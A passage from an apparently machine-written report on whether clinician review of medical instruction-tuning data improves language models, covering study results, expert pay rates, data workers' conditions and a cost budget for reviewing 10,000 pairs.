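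| Clinicians' rating | Flan-PaLM (%) | Med-PaLM (%) | Clinicians' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

The first two rows show a very large improvement from only 65 examples. But the share of answers with incorrect content didn't fall. It rose slightly, which could easily be chance because only one clinician rated each answer. Flan-PaLM already had a good deal of medical knowledge and answered 67.6% of US licensing-exam questions correctly. The examples seem to have trained it to use that knowledge to give fuller and safer answers, but not to make fewer mistakes.

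The study is good evidence that a small set of expert-written examples can improve a model, but it doesn't measure the value of review. The clinicians both wrote the answers and selected among them, and the researchers compared the result with a model that had none of these examples. To separate the effects of selection and medical expertise, the researchers would also have needed one model tuned with the discarded pairs included and another tuned on 65 answers by capable writers without medical training.

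Prompt tuning also makes the result weaker evidence about SFT. A few numbers in front of a request can change how a model answers but can store few facts, so a wrong dose among the 65 examples might have done less damage than it would in SFT. Today's models also start out much better than Flan-PaLM, so 65 examples have less to improve.

### Studies with and without review

Experts have reviewed at least part of about a dozen of the instruction datasets discussed so far, including DoctorFLAN, SafeMed-R1's data and the Thai and Polish collections. Only the Huawei dataset seems to have been used to compare the same model tuned with and without the experts' changes. That comparison did not include tuning on the data with the bad pairs removed or on a random subset.

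SafeMed-R1 has by far the largest review, but its results don't separate the effect of the review from the effect of SFT itself. Ding and colleagues compared the original model, Qwen3-32B, with the same model after SFT on data that clinicians had reviewed.

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average on medical exams (%) | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| Safety (score out of 100) | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Ethics (score out of 100) | 64.7 | 80.0 |

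The safety and ethics scores rose a lot and the exam scores barely moved. The training data included material on the same areas of safety and ethics as the tests, so the large gain there is unsurprising. Without a model trained on the unreviewed data, we can't separate the effect of the physicians' work from that of the material itself. The physicians left 81% of the items unchanged, so the unreviewed data might have produced much the same model.

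Lin and Wei-Kocsis (2025) appear to report the missing test in *LLM4Sweat*. They tuned two small models to answer questions about hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating), with and without what they call expert evaluation. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5% for one model and from 82.5% to 90.0% for the other.

However, a language model did the reviewing instead of experts. Its 40 approved answers were added to the original 180 training examples, so the "reviewed" dataset was also 22% larger. GPT-5 had written those 180 examples from the test questions, which makes all the scores hard to trust. The gains were also small, at five and six more correct answers out of 80. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about expert review and little about whether review in general improves a model.

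*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025), a better-designed study, used one model to write questions about medical images and another to check them. Giving the writing model more context and a rubric raised the trained model's average score from 55.15 to 57.33, and adding the check then raised it to 57.56. The first change therefore gained more than nine times as much as the second. A physician who improves the instructions before a model writes 10,000 pairs may likewise do more good than one who corrects the pairs afterwards, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

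Shi and colleagues have nearly everything they need to test the effect of clinicians' review directly. They started from 100,000 patients' questions and the replies from an online consultation service. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the replies as relatively safe, and then revised 45,000 of them. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the revised replies, leaving the other 20,000 unreviewed. Training one model on 20,000 reviewed replies and another on the 20,000 unreviewed ones would show how much the clinicians added to GPT-5.6 Sol's work.

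Their main experiment instead used the reviewed replies as a standard for choosing among other pairs. An algorithm gives each unreviewed pair a weight, trains the model on the weighted pairs, and raises the weights of pairs that help the model predict the reviewed replies. On a test of patient safety, the resulting models gave safe answers 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points more often than models trained on data chosen by the next-best selection methods. These results compare ways of selecting data, so they don't measure the effect of the review itself. But they suggest that a developer who can review only part of a dataset can use that part to filter the rest.

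Checking a sample before training is more common than any of these comparisons. For *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025), a pulmonologist read 50 synthetic reports on heart and lung sounds. All 50 were consistent with the source data, but six added a detail that the source didn't support. For *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, reviewers read 1,000 randomly selected generated questions and refined the answers where necessary. Checks like these measure the quality of the data, but they can't show whether six unsupported details in 50 reports make a model worse.

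Outside instruction tuning, the best positive result still comes from the 2019 experiment on clinical trial abstracts, where expert labels for the hardest abstracts raised the model's score by five points.

### The case for leaving experts out

Some developers get strong results without having an expert read each pair. For *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker*, ServiceNow used an LLM judge, ran code, and had software check the format of structured output and remove duplicates, unsafe material, obviously poor samples and anything that overlapped with the tests. Its recipe describes no stage at which experts read the pairs.

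The finished model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests, matching the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. It also scored 88% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. These were excellent results for a 15-billion-parameter model in 2025, and they show that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without paying experts to read millions of pairs. They don't show how much the automatic checks contributed, because they reflect the whole recipe, including a lot of further pretraining.

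This argument is convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but weaker for medical or legal advice, which no program can check. ServiceNow also says it didn't pursue safety in as much depth as performance, and a high score on contest problems isn't evidence that a model gives safe advice about metoprolol.

Automatic checks can fail even on code. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared the results of checking Python solutions with tests written by a language model and with tests written by experienced programmers. The two sets of results barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.07), while results from junior and senior programmers' tests agreed well (0.77). Kappa can be low because most solutions pass, but that wouldn't explain why the programmers' tests agreed so much better. As with the scoring rules in MedCalc-Bench, an expert's time may be better spent correcting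 the tests than reading the solutions.

### Pay for expert reviewers in 2026

Expert pay varies widely by field. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Ordinary offers are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertisements on the platforms that supply this work and calculates each platform's median hourly rate for the four weeks to December 4, 2026.

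| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

The gap is partly because platforms hire in different countries and at different levels of seniority. Medicine here includes both nurses and cardiologists. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to postgraduate students, or to people with a degree and two or three years' experience, so a medical reviewer on some platforms earns less than a generalist at Mercor. A developer who buys "physician-reviewed" data should ask what the physicians earned and what qualifications the vendor checked.

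These are the rates that workers see. A developer who hires through a platform also pays the platform's own fee.

The advertised hourly rates also overstate what most people earn, because the work is irregular. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is roughly $133 per contractor per day, or less than three hours of work at $50 an hour.

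### Working conditions that affect the data

For a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them through Mercor. In the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), almost all the Mercor workers say that as a project goes on, the requirements increase, the time limits shrink and the pay falls.

One retail specialist had to write requests that a chatbot would fail to handle. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At that point she turned off the company's monitoring software and asked two chatbots to help. She was writing tasks, not reviewing them, but a reviewer under similar pressure could easily do the same.

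The monitoring software may also discourage careful checking. It prompts workers who haven't typed for several minutes to confirm that they are still working, and they may not be paid for time it classes as unproductive. A physician who spends ten minutes reading the prescribing information for metoprolol could therefore lose pay for that time.

A television writer in the same report turned the timer off while reading instructions and whenever a task ran over its limit, so that he would seem faster. Unrecorded work like this makes the recorded time per item too low. A manager who uses those records to plan the next project will set limits that honest workers can't meet.

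Sudden dismissals waste whatever training the reviewers have had. Longreads quotes a screenwriter who was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. A project that replaces its reviewers every few weeks has to calibrate each new group or skip calibration.

All of this evidence comes from interviews and personal accounts, and nobody has measured how much these conditions raise the error rate. To improve them, a developer can pay for time spent reading and looking things up, base time limits on a pilot rather than a target, and keep the same reviewers until the end. The developer can also plant errors in the data to test whether reviewers catch fewer of them under a shorter time limit.

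### A budget for 10,000 pairs

The Huawei linguists finished about six pairs an hour, including rewriting, and SafeMed-R1's physicians may have given about 12 approvals an hour.

The budget below is for 10,000 pairs of medical advice, 10% of which contain an error. It assumes that reviewers are paid $100 an hour and give ten verdicts an hour, and that a correction takes twice as long as a verdict. It also assumes that two reviewers disagree on 15% of pairs, and that a senior physician paid $150 an hour settles five disagreements an hour. Writing the checklist, testing the reviewers and planting errors take 100 hours in total under any plan. The budget excludes platform fees and computing.

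- **Full review.** Two physicians judge every pair.
- **Risk-based review.** Two physicians judge the 2,000 pairs that deal with drugs, doses or urgent symptoms. A language model screens the other 8,000 and flags 800, half of them correctly. One physician reads those 800 and a random 300 of the pairs the model passed.
- **Sample audit.** One physician reads 874 random pairs, enough to test for a 2% error rate if the physician notices 60% of errors. The senior physician checks about 50 reported errors.

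| | Full review | Risk-based review | Sample audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Verdicts | $200,000 | $51,000 | $8,700 |
| Adjudication | $45,000 | $9,000 | $1,500 |
| Corrections | $20,000 | $12,000 | None |
| Total | $275,000 | $82,000 | $20,200 |

Reading the pairs costs far more than correcting them. Under full review, the developer pays $20 per pair for two verdicts, and nine out of ten pairs turn out to be fine. At the civil rights attorney's rate of $400 an hour, the verdicts alone would cost $800,000.

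If the physicians miss nothing, full review corrects all 1,000 errors at $275 each. Risk-based review corrects 600 at about $137 each and leaves 400 in the pairs the developer judged less dangerous. Whether those 400 matter depends on how good that judgment was. A pair about exercise could be in the low-risk group and still give bad advice to someone with a heart condition.

Starting with the audit makes sense because it can stop early. At a 10% error rate, a physician who notices 60% of errors would find a sixth error after about 100 pairs, or ten hours of reading. The developer would then know that the dataset had failed the 2% limit, at a cost of about $1,000 plus preparation. If the dataset is good, the audit might show that the other two plans are unnecessary.

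For the controlled test, having two experts judge four models' answers to 740 questions, at 20 answers an hour, would take about 300 hours and cost $30,000. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* recruited physicians from a mailing list of 13,000, but the cost of expert hours still limited its human evaluation to the larger models.

Still, the $30,000 test costs only about a ninth as much as full review, and a developer can run it before paying to review the rest of the data. Reviewing a first batch of 2,000 pairs would cost about $53,000 plus preparation. If the model trained on the corrected batch is clearly better, the developer can go ahead with the other 8,000. If it isn't, the result is harder to interpret, because 200 corrected pairs may be too few to make a visible difference even when 1,000 would.
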